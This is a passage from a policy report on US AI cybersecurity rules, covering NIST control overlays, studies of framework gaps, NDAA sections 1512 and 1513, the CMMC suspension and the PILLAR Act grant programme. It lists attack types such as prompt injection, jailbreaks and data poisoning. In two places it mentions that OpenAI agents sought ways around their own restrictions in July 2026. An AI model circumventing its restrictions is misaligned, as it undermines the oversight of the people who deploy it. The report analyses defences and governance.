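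However, under SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST's outline suggests that software should check incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is reasonable for the vehicle model, whose inputs are mostly numbers, but David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against making that comparison for language models. If NIST repeated the sentence in the generative volume, organisations might buy a filter and think they had solved the problem.

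### Studies of what existing frameworks miss

Two recent studies compare frameworks with lists of AI risks, and both conclude that the frameworks leave large gaps. In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) reviewed research and official guidance to identify ten causes of security failure when governments adopt AI. They then searched the text of five frameworks for provisions on each cause and rated the coverage as full (explicit controls or lines of responsibility), partial (general guidance that would need substantial adaptation) or none (nothing relevant found).

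| Cause of failure | NIST CSF 2.0 | ISO 27001 | COBIT | NIST AI RMF | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff adopt AI faster than rules change | None | None | None | Partial | None |
| No unit is responsible for staff use of AI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| No policy on buying AI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Too few security staff for the workload | Partial | None | None | None | None |
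| Too many alerts | None | None | None | None | None |
| Weaknesses at suppliers | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Staff use of unapproved AI | None | None | None | None | None |
| Data sent to other jurisdictions | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Decisions nobody can explain | None | None | None | Full | Full |
| Poor understanding of AI among staff | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

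NIST publishes the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is one for managing AI. COBIT is a framework for governing IT.

Several of the study's citations are wrong. It bases the CSF's "full" rating for suppliers on "SC.AS-01" and "SC.AS-02", which are not codes in the framework. The CSF's supply chain outcomes are under GV.SC, so the rating may still be right. The AI RMF's "partial" rating for keeping up with adoption is based on GV.OC-04, which belongs to the CSF and covers services that outsiders depend on. The paper also attributes an "Explain" function to the AI RMF, which has only four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), as the paper notes. It cites control A.5.31 of ISO 27001 for data protection, but that control covers legal and contractual obligations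 in general.

The text is also inconsistent with the table. Salahuddin and colleagues write that four causes remain unaddressed in all five frameworks, but two of the four have at least one "partial" in the table. The "none" for unapproved AI is also doubtful, because CSF outcome DE.CM-03 covers monitoring staff activity and use of technology, which seems to meet the study's own definition of "partial". Salahuddin and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgements and that they did not use interviews, case studies or a formal coding process.

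Still, the point about unapproved AI deserves attention, because no overlay can protect a system that the security team doesn't know about. The paper cites a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard in which more than 80 percent of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38 percent had shared confidential work data with AI platforms. UpGuard has a commercial interest in the subject, but even a much lower figure would matter.

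In the other comparison, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), Cisco rated its own new framework and four sets of existing guidance on seven dimensions. "NIST AML" is the taxonomy of attacks, and "industry" refers to guidance from other companies.

| Dimension | Covered by | Partly covered by | Not covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Cisco | NIST AML, industry | MITRE ATLAS, OWASP |
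| AI security | Cisco, MITRE ATLAS, OWASP | NIST AML, industry | – |
| Whole life cycle | Cisco, NIST AML | MITRE ATLAS, OWASP, industry | – |
| Multiple agents and tools | Cisco | NIST AML, OWASP, industry | MITRE ATLAS |
| Images, audio and other media | Cisco | NIST AML, industry | MITRE ATLAS, OWASP |
| Supply chain | Cisco | All four others | – |
| Combining all of these in one framework | Cisco | NIST AML | MITRE ATLAS, OWASP, industry |

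Cisco rates its own framework as covering every dimension, which is unsurprising because most of the dimensions are also the principles its researchers used to design the framework. Some of the other ratings are hard to understand. For example, NIST's taxonomy gets only "partial" for AI security, although it is entirely about attacks on AI. The table cites no provisions to support its ratings, and it predates NIST's November 2026 draft, which gives agents much more attention.

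Chang and colleagues list threats under 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, which a security team could use to plan tests. But the table is weak evidence that the other frameworks are inadequate, and it mainly compares ways of classifying attacks rather than the controls that would stop them.

Neither study rates SP 800-53 or measures whether organisations that follow a framework suffer fewer successful attacks. NIST's unfinished outline is better evidence on whether existing controls can cover AI, because in it NIST tries to apply particular controls to particular attacks.

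### Extend the catalogue or write separate standards?

NIST argues for extending its catalogue of security controls to AI because existing defences can address most of the risks, even though AI brings new attacks. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". Many organisations already use the catalogue and have procedures for assessing its controls, so they "don't have to start from scratch", according to the webinar announcement (NIST, 2025). Federal agencies are also legally required to use the catalogue, whereas a separate standard would start without a legal mandate or trained auditors.

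In a public comment, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington research institute, similarly argues that the government learned lessons about access control, supply chains and tracing attackers when it connected its computers to networks, and that these lessons apply directly to agents. But it also warns that agents could increase both the impact and the stealth of attacks that Russia, China and Iran have already tried on ordinary language models.

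The main objection is that older controls rest on assumptions that do not always hold for AI systems. Access controls determine what a program may do, but a manipulated assistant can cause harm while staying within its permissions. Supplier rules have a similar problem. Salahuddin and colleagues point out that these rules were written for software purchases, whereas many agencies now send requests to a model that runs on the vendor's computers. The vendor could replace that model without the agency installing anything.

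NIST can address part of this by adding controls, and in the outline it asks for suggestions for controls that are not already in SP 800-53. For example, it could add a requirement to repeat security tests whenever a vendor changes its model, without creating a new standard.

Chang and colleagues argue for a broader, unified framework that would deal with harmful content and security together. They say organisations face a patchwork of partial guidance, and that attackers combine problems which existing frameworks treat separately. For example, an attacker might use prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal training data at the same time. The Hacking Policy Council, in its comments on the profile, asked NIST to keep harmful content and security separate. The Council's approach is better for auditors, because they can check whether an account can open a file, but people can reasonably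 disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

The case for separate standards is stronger for companies that develop the most capable models. NIST wrote its catalogue for organisations whose software does not look for ways around its restrictions, but OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026. A dedicated standard could require developers to test for this behaviour, strengthen containment and set conditions for stopping a test. However, it would have the same limitation as an overlay, because there is not yet a method for verifying that a model will resist every malicious instruction or stay within its assignment.

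In practice, governments are doing both. European standards bodies are drafting a dedicated cybersecurity standard for AI. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has its own framework for examining how banks use AI. OCC (2026) divides it into 16 components, including cybersecurity, and includes illustrative controls. But another component extends the rules banks already follow for managing the risks of their models.

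NIST is also combining the two approaches in its work on AI incidents. After a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) identified two areas for future work: updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents, and exploring new resources for model developers. This division seems sensible, because an agency that uses an AI assistant mostly needs to apply familiar controls to unfamiliar accounts and data, while a frontier developer has problems that the catalogue hardly addresses. Extending the catalogue should also be the faster option, yet almost 16 months after the concept paper, NIST had not published a full draft of any overlay.

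## AI security as a condition of US government contracts

Companies can ignore NIST's profile and overlays, but they have to follow the terms of their government contracts. In December 2025, Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, to tell the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) to write security requirements for the AI it buys and make its suppliers follow them. Civilian agencies buy AI under separate rules, which mostly treat it as another kind of cloud software.

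### How a standard becomes a contract duty

The Pentagon's existing cybersecurity rules show how a technical standard usually becomes a contract requirement. NIST's SP 800-171 lists 110 requirements for protecting "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as a technical drawing of an aircraft part. The standard doesn't bind companies by itself. But a clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the government's general purchasing rules, requires contractors holding such information to implement the standard and report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

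For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they complied. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme was meant to change that by adding assessments at three levels. Level 1 covers basic safeguards, and companies assess themselves. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and for many contracts an accredited outside firm has to check compliance. Level 3 adds requirements for the most sensitive work, and government assessors check compliance with them.

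A contractor that lies about its compliance can be liable under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses plus penalties. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, would pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. The company had reported a score of 104 out of 110 on SP 800-171. A consulting firm later told the company that its real score was −142, and the company took almost a year to correct the record.

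These requirements take years to set up. Some provisions of the 2026 act have no effect until officials amend the purchasing rules, which can take two to four years or longer, according to *FY 2026 NDAA*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 defence act and became final only in autumn 2025, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

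These rules also protect only the government's information on a contractor's computers, not the product the contractor sells. An AI developer could pass a Level 2 assessment of the network where it keeps Pentagon documents while storing the weights of its commercial model on another, poorly protected network. Closing that gap requires a rule about AI systems themselves.

### Section 1512: the Pentagon's own AI

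Section 1512 of the 2026 act is about how the Pentagon secures the AI it uses. It gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for AI across the whole department. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, names the threats the policy must address:

- model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a saved model file so that it runs when someone loads the file
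- tampering with models
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction, or copying a model's behaviour or contents by querying it
- jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions
- supply chain attacks.

This requirement is unusually specific for a statute, and a general computer security policy would not satisfy it. The policy must also cover testing, auditing, monitoring and staff training, and adopt industry-recognised frameworks. It will be most useful against prompt injection if it limits what a model can do after an injection succeeds.

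The section also required the department to review its current practices and report to the two Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps and assess the risks from AI software that staff use without authorisation, including models from foreign countries of concern. This at least makes the department look for the unapproved AI that Salahuddin and colleagues thought existing frameworks missed. The report must also list any extra resources the department needs, but the section provides no money.

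### Section 1513: the Pentagon's suppliers

Section 1513 is the provision that applies to companies. It requires the Secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI the department acquires, and then to "amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or take other similar action" so that contractors must follow it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) has the full text.

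It covers any AI or machine learning system that the department acquires, along with the system's source code, model weights and training data, details of the methods used to build it, and the software used to evaluate its trustworthiness. It applies to companies with a Pentagon contract or other agreement under which they develop, deploy, store or host such a system.

A contractor that only uses a chatbot to draft its reports seems to fall outside the section, since the Pentagon has not acquired the chatbot. The position of subcontractors is less clear. If a defence company rents servers from a cloud provider to run a model for the Pentagon, the provider may have no agreement with the department. The new rules would need to require the main contractor to pass the duties on.

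The framework must cover insider threats, staff training, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Prompt injection is not on this list, although the framework has to cover "all relevant aspects" of security and could treat it as a form of tampering. (The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) mixes up the two sections here. It attributes counterfeit parts, data poisoning and the instruction to extend existing frameworks to section 1512, but they are in section 1513.)

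Neither section mentions an AI system that breaks its own restrictions without an outside attacker, as OpenAI's agents did seven months later.

Congress told the Pentagon that the framework should, "to the maximum extent feasible", draw on NIST's SP 800 series, which includes the control catalogue SP 800-53, and extend existing defence frameworks, including CMMC. This spares contractors a second system of audits, but it makes the AI rules depend on two projects that are behind schedule.

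The requirements have to be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. The strictest should protect the most capable AI systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want, to a level similar to that of national security systems (the government's classified and military networks). That would be a very large step up for a commercial developer. But under the section, any such extra requirements should also apply to all the department's software where feasible, with special components for AI only where needed.

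The Secretary must consider what security requirements would cost the department and how much they would harm the country's technological leadership. In particular, the Secretary must weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the security benefits. The requirements should also be narrowly tailored, so that a company that only stores a model does not have the same duties as the one that trained it.

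The text does not specify how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, so a lot depends on who decides. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, think the section gives security at least as much weight as speed. But they contrast it with Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, in which he declares that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". They expect the Pentagon to lean towards speed unless Congress keeps checking. That seems right, because officials can see the harm from a delayed contract at once but may never see the benefit of preventing a theft.

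### What the Pentagon has delivered

The act was signed on 18 December 2025, so its 180-day deadlines fell on 16 June 2026. The table also includes section 1533, which requires a team of officials to write a common method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses or might buy.

| Due | What the act requires | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | A team to assess AI models | 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | A department-wide AI security policy | 1512 |
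| 16 June 2026 | An update to Congress on the supplier framework | 1513 |
| 31 August 2026 | A report to Congress on current practices and gaps | 1512 |
| 1 June 2027 | The assessment framework for AI models | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of all major AI systems in use | 1533 |
| No date | The supplier framework and the contract rules | 1513 |

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the policy, the update or the August report. It may have delivered some of them privately, because the act requires reports to committees, not to the public. In July, *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, noted that the June deadline for the update had passed and argued that the framework's content mattered more than the report about it. But contractors cannot price or build to requirements they have not seen, so an unpublished framework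 is not much better for them than none.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, the day the section 1512 report was due. The guidance covers the use of AI to write software, not the security of the AI systems the department buys.

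The most important omission in the table is in the last row, where Congress set a date for an update on the supplier framework but none for the framework itself. If the rule change took the two to four years that Greenberg Traurig mentions, counted from the act's signing, contractors would first see an AI security clause between December 2027 and December 2029.

Section 1533 has firmer deadlines and a narrower scope. The assessment framework must include security requirements as well as standards for performance, testing and ethics, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The 2028 deadline for assessments applies only to "major" systems, which Basumallik and colleagues note are those with at least 500 users a year in the department, excluding systems used only for research or testing. A very capable model available to 50 analysts would not need an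 assessment by then, even though a thief might want it more than a popular tool for summarising documents.

### CMMC stalls

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II of CMMC, which was due to start on 10 November and would have made outside assessments a common condition of contracts. Singsit (2026), in *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, attributes the decision to concerns about the burden on small contractors. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that another likely reason was that many businesses were struggling to meet existing standards. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reports that Phase I self-assessments continue.

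A lighter process could keep the same security if the burden was the paperwork, but it would mainly hide failures if companies weren't meeting the requirements. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed loosening the standard. The Pentagon collected a large amount of feedback from contractors over the summer, and its task force set out several short- and medium-term steps in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

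The suspension matters for AI in two ways. The Pentagon is supposed to extend CMMC to AI systems, and it can hardly finish doing so while redesigning the programme. And if self-assessment remains the norm, AI developers would grade their own protection of model weights. MORSECORP's self-assessed score was off by 246 points even though the standard had a fixed list of requirements and a published scoring method, and no such method exists yet for AI.

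### What the 2027 defence bill would change

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the next defence act on 8 December, and the House published a version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers still had differences to settle.

One provision of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is directly about securing AI. Section 234 would create a pilot programme for "automated data security posture management" in AI systems. Tools of this kind search an organisation's systems for sensitive data and flag places where too many people or programs can access it. The pilot would give the Pentagon experience with these tools but would not oblige suppliers to do anything.

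Two earlier, more ambitious proposals appear in a subcommittee draft from May, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Bills often change a good deal between that stage and the final vote.

The first would set up a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident would include an AI system causing unintended harm, operating "outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails", or behaving in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. This definition covers near misses and agents that break their own restrictions. Contractors and subcontractors could report problems in good faith without losing work because of the report. For the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would have to confirm that a fix was in place before continuing to use the system. Basumallik and colleagues found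 provisions on incident reporting in both the House and the Senate drafts, which improves the idea's chances of becoming law.

The second would create a process for making new AI models available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It would include security reviews, adversarial testing and a register of each model's versions and security status, which would help the department notice when a vendor had replaced a model. The process would also have to comply with sections 1512 and 1513. But 30 days is very little time to examine a frontier model, and the draft would measure the department's success by how fast it deploys models, with no equivalent target for security.

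A separate bipartisan Senate bill from October would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Under the bill, guidance for those contractors would be voluntary.

### How civilian agencies buy AI

Civilian agencies have no equivalent of section 1513. Their main security check is FedRAMP, a programme run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. A cloud provider goes through one assessment against controls from SP 800-53, and every agency can then rely on the result. Most commercial AI reaches agencies as a cloud service, so FedRAMP applies to it. But assessors use the same general controls as for other cloud services. They check a chatbot's servers, accounts and logs, and the provider can pass without showing how the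 chatbot responds to an email containing malicious instructions. FedRAMP's main change for AI, in August 2025, was to start giving AI chat services priority in the queue. This makes them available sooner but adds no protection.

Section 1533 requires the Pentagon's new assessment framework to include FedRAMP's security requirements. If NIST finished its overlays and FedRAMP adopted them, the same AI controls could apply to suppliers of both civilian agencies and the military.

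In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, issued a memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, that directs agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. This rule is specific to AI and protects the government's data, but it does little to protect the model. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test and monitor AI in "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits. That duty falls on the agency, and security problems are only one of the things monitoring might detect. A third memorandum, from December 2025, covers whether language models give accurate and politically neutral answers and has no real bearing on security.

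GSA came closest to an AI security clause for civilian contracts. In March 2026 it proposed terms for the "basic safeguarding" of AI systems sold through its main purchasing schedule. The proposed terms would have restricted what vendors could do with government data and favoured American AI. These protections are worthwhile for a customer, but they leave out much of what section 1513 covers, such as poisoned training data and the theft of model weights.

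### Can the government's purchasing power set a standard for everyone?

Crowell & Moring predicts that, because the Pentagon buys so much, its rules will significantly affect the wider market and may become a de facto standard. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that pushed for section 1513, likewise expects the section to give companies a market incentive to design AI securely.

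The argument is strongest for model weights. If a developer sells the same model to the Pentagon and to the public, a thief who copies the weights from the commercial servers has the Pentagon's model too, so strong protection for the government copy alone would be pointless. The same is true of training data, because a backdoor planted during training is in every copy of the model.

Government contract requirements benefit other customers much less when they cover the protections that surround a model in use. A company can give the Pentagon a separate service with strict permissions, full logs and human approval for risky actions, and sell everyone else a version without them. A hospital that buys the ordinary version would gain nothing from the stricter one. Section 1513 encourages this separation because it calls for requirements that are narrowly tailored to the systems the department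 acquires.

Compliance costs are harder for small firms to bear. When the Pentagon issued its CMMC rule in 2024, it estimated that a small company would spend about $105,000 over three years on a Level 2 outside assessment and the related paperwork, not including the cost of meeting the requirements. A large AI developer could easily afford that, but a firm of 15 people that adapts an open model to predict engine failures might decide that defence work is not worth it. Section 1513's proportionality rule could spare such a firm the toughest requirements, but the firm might still need the assessment if the Pentagon runs the AI rules through CMMC. The July suspension also suggests that purchasing power has limits, since a very large buyer gave way partly because its smaller suppliers could not bear the burden.

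Frontier developers have a different advantage because the Pentagon badly wants their products. Basumallik and colleagues describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave Secretary Hegseth 120 days to update purchasing procedures so that the department could quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors. A department under orders to move that fast is poorly placed to insist on a year of security work first. The Pentagon and Anthropic had already clashed over contract terms in February. That dispute was not about cybersecurity, but it showed that the department and a leading developer can fail to agree on a contract, in which case the department cannot use one to impose security requirements.

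Purchasing rules also miss developers that do not seek government contracts. Section 1532 of the 2026 act bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research. But American companies outside the defence sector can still download and run those models. DFARS also does not cover a school district or water utility that does so, because it does not supply the Pentagon.

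## AI in US cybersecurity grants to state and local governments

A school district or water utility that accepts federal money can come under federal security conditions even if it sells nothing to the Pentagon. The main channel is the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in the infrastructure law of November 2021 with $1 billion over four years. The *Protecting Information by Local Leaders for Agency Resilience Act* (the PILLAR Act) would renew the programme and add AI to its statute. The U.S. House of Representatives passed the bill in November 2025, but it has stalled in the Senate, and states are still asking Congress to replace the original money.

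### How the programme works

CISA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, both part of the Department of Homeland Security, run the programme. Only states, territories and tribal governments can apply, so a county or town depends on its state to apply.

The applicant submits a cybersecurity plan, which must describe 16 things listed in the law, including how the state and its local governments will track systems and user accounts, look for vulnerabilities, and keep services running during an attack. The state can then use the grant to carry out or revise the plan, respond to an imminent threat, or do other activities the department approves. It can spend no more than 5 percent of the grant on administration.

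At least 80 percent of the grant's value must reach local governments, including at least 25 percent for rural areas. If the local governments agree, the state can provide services instead of cash, such as one monitoring service offered to every town. SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) reports that the 80 percent rule prompted many states to plan security for the "whole of state" instead of only their own agencies. It also mentions criticism of the matching rules, which make states and localities pay part of the cost. By fiscal 2025 the federal share was 60 percent for a single applicant and 70 percent for a group.

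A grant programme can enforce a security practice by refusing applications that leave it out, forbidding certain purchases, or paying a larger share of the costs for applicants that have adopted it. The PILLAR Act uses all three. But a state can avoid every condition by not applying, so the conditions work only if the state wants the money enough to accept them.

Some evidence suggests that the planning condition is useful. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's bill report, *Protecting Information by Local Leaders for Agency Resilience Act* (2025), witnesses at an April 2025 hearing testified that the required plans helped recipients direct money to vulnerable networks and services. They asked Congress not to change the requirements.

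### AI in the PILLAR Act, clause by clause

The bill uses a 2020 statute's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Both a chatbot and a program that predicts when a pump will fail meet this definition. Because the definition is already in law, the president's order on the term "super intelligence" would not change which systems qualify.

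The bill also defines an "artificial intelligence system" as any software, hardware or tool that runs partly or wholly on AI, but never uses the term again. The operative clauses instead refer to information systems and operational technology, "including either or both of such systems using artificial intelligence". Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, such as the valves in a water plant.

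That phrase determines which systems the grants can protect. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, treats it as expanding the programme to cover investments in AI. The phrase probably changes little for ordinary office software, since a city's chatbot is already an information system, but it more clearly expands the programme to operational technology. The grants can also protect systems that a vendor runs on a government's behalf, which matters because many towns will rent AI instead of hosting it.

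Most of the remaining references to AI concern the state's plan:

| Provision | What the bill would require or allow | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and monitoring | The plan describes how the state will track systems, accounts and network traffic, including systems that use AI | Securing AI |
| Vulnerability assessments | The plan describes continuous testing, with the greatest risks first | Securing AI |
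| Best practices | These may include a NIST or CISA framework, and "technologies such as artificial intelligence" | Mostly AI for cyber defence |
| Modernisation reviews | The plan describes a process that aligns the security goals of IT, operational technology and AI | Securing AI |
| Measuring progress | The plan includes metrics for reducing risks to systems, including those that use AI | Securing AI |
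| GAO review every three years | GAO examines how far a sample of grants led to AI adoption | Neither |

The reporting requirement in the last row is a missed opportunity, because the bill would have GAO tell Congress how much AI the recipients had adopted but not whether they had secured it.

The bill would also forbid using grant money to buy software or hardware that does not align with relevant CISA guidance, including its "Secure by Design" advice that manufacturers build security into their products. It would likewise forbid buying products that do not align with CISA guidance and come from a "foreign entity of concern", a term from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 that roughly covers organisations tied to adversary governments such as China's.

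The second prohibition adds very little to the first, because a product must fail CISA's guidance before either applies. A Chinese AI product that met the guidance would apparently be allowed. The committee's report, which predates the House's final amendments, describes a stricter rule that bars states from buying from such entities at all. If Congress wants that rule, it should change "and" to "or" in the clause.

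Both prohibitions also leave a gap for AI because they apply to purchases, and a county can download an openly available Chinese model for free. The clause does not make clear whether paying an American contractor to install that model counts as buying a product the foreign company developed.

### Permission to spend and a duty to secure

The bill would clearly allow states to spend grant money on securing AI. It would also allow them to spend it on AI tools for defence, such as software that sorts security alerts. But it contains only a weak duty to secure any AI system.

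The plan has to describe "to the extent practicable" how the state will monitor and test its systems. A state could write a page about AI, have its plan approved, and still spend the whole grant on firewalls. None of the clauses mentions prompt injection, poisoned data or the permissions of AI agents, unlike the list of threats that Congress gave the Pentagon in section 1512 of the 2026 defence act. The committee's report is also consistent with AI spending being optional. It says only that states "are encouraged" to use the grants to manage AI risk, and suggests that they keep a continuous inventory of AI components and check them for vulnerabilities.

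The bill specifies that writing a state's plan does not give the planning committee authority to make decisions about the state's systems, including those that use AI. The committee could recommend, for example, that a police department restrict a new AI assistant, but whoever runs the system would still make the decision.

The ban on products that conflict with CISA guidance could be much stronger. If CISA published guidance on AI products, recommending for example that every agent have its own account and a log of its actions, the ban would make that voluntary advice mandatory for anything bought with a grant. This would work only if the guidance were specific enough for a purchasing officer to check whether a product complies.

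### Splitting the cost of a $1 million project

If a state planned a $1 million project to list the AI tools its counties use and give each AI agent a separate account with limited access, the federal government could pay up to $600,000 (60 percent) under the bill, or $700,000 (70 percent) if a group applied. Each limit would rise by five percentage points, or $50,000, if the applicant met a condition on multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password.

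| Applicant | Federal share | Federal money | State and local money |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 60% | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| One state that meets the authentication condition | 65% | $650,000 | $350,000 |
| A group | 70% | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| A group that meets the authentication condition | 75% | $750,000 | $250,000 |

In the first row, at least $480,000 of the federal money would have to reach local governments as cash or services, including at least $150,000 for rural areas.

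The percentages apply to the total cost, not the grant, so the match is larger than it may look. A state that received a $1 million grant at the 60 percent rate would have to contribute about $667,000 of its own money. A group that received the same grant at the 70 percent rate would have to contribute about $429,000.

The bill would make the matching requirement easier to manage by applying it to the grant as a whole. The committee reports that each project currently needs its own match, which small local governments find difficult. Under the bill, a state could contribute more to a poor town's project and less to a rich one's.

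It is unclear who would get the group rate. The law defines a group as two or more eligible applicants, meaning states or tribes, so by that wording two counties would not qualify. Yet in its report, the committee encourages several counties in one state to apply together for a group grant, and it expects CISA to explain what would qualify.

To earn the extra five points, an applicant would have to implement multifactor authentication by 1 October 2027 for the critical infrastructure in its jurisdiction, including AI systems that are part of it. The higher rates would then apply from fiscal 2028 to fiscal 2033.

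This is the bill's most direct reward for a security practice, but $50,000 on a $1 million project is not much. The committee interprets critical infrastructure to include water systems, transit, emergency services and local power distribution, so a state might have to get hundreds of organisations to change how their staff log in. But a state that received a $5 million grant every year would need about $640,000 less in matching funds each year. An applicant that "enables" multifactor authentication can also meet the condition, so CISA might accept a utility that offers it without requiring staff to use it. The committee expects CISA to decide which methods count and recommends that they at least resist phishing.

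Because the deadline is fixed, any delay in passing the bill leaves states less time to comply. The bill has already been pending for more than a year, and if it became law in spring 2027, states would have about six months.

The bill would also require states to plan for the end of the grant, including metrics for taking over all or part of the cost of what they buy. This is particularly important for AI security because much of it is continuing work, such as monitoring and repeated testing. A town that used a grant to buy a year of monitoring for its chatbot would need to pay for the second year or turn off either the monitoring or the chatbot.

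### The bill's progress

The programme's authority was due to end on 30 September 2025. In August, Representative Andrew Garbarino proposed attaching a renewal to another bill (Garbarino, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). In September the Homeland Security Committee approved the PILLAR Act by 21 votes to 1, but the programme lapsed at the end of the month, just before a 43-day government shutdown.

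The deal that ended the shutdown revived the programme until 30 January 2026 but provided no money for new grants, according to StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants funding remains unclear* (2025). The House passed the PILLAR Act by voice vote on 17 November 2025. Dowdall and Conover, in *Congress Considers Bills to Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*, report that Senators Maggie Hassan and John Cornyn introduced a renewal bill, S. 3251, on 1 December. It is simpler than the PILLAR Act and went to the Senate's homeland security committee.

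Accounts of the PILLAR Act give different end dates. Route Fifty's *Government funding deal reups cyber grant program* (2025) describes a ten-year extension, and the House committee's report includes a CBO estimate in which the programme runs until 2035. The text that the House passed ends the programme in 2033. The dates most likely differ because the House amended the bill after the committee approved it.

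Congress kept the programme going with short extensions. In January 2026, negotiators agreed to extend it to 30 September, the end of the fiscal year (Federal News Network, *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service*, 2026).

In June, supporters drafted an amendment to attach the PILLAR Act to the 2027 defence bill, because defence bills often carry unrelated measures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the references to AI and the 2033 end date. It also required plans to cover water, power, communications and transport systems that serve military bases, so that the measure would fit a defence bill. The attempt had not renewed the grant program by 1 September, when Quinlan (2026) reported in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* that the House bill had not moved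 out of the Senate.

The programme's legal status in December 2026 is unclear. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the law's extensions, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extends several cybersecurity laws by name but not this programme. The funding division, *Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), also from the committee, carries forward four sections of an earlier spending law, which might include the programme's extension. Even if they do, the stopgap bars agencies from using its money to start or resume activities that had no funding in fiscal 2026.

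The Senate has little time left to pass the PILLAR Act. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it and get it through the House again.

### The missing money

Even if the PILLAR Act became law, states could not spend anything until Congress made a separate appropriation. The 2021 law, by contrast, provided four years of funding in advance, as Dowdall and Conover point out. The new bill gives no amount and makes the programme "subject to the availability of appropriations".

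CBO had to assume a funding level, so it used the past average of $250 million a year. It estimated that the grants and their administration would cost $869 million up to 2030 if Congress kept funding them at that level.

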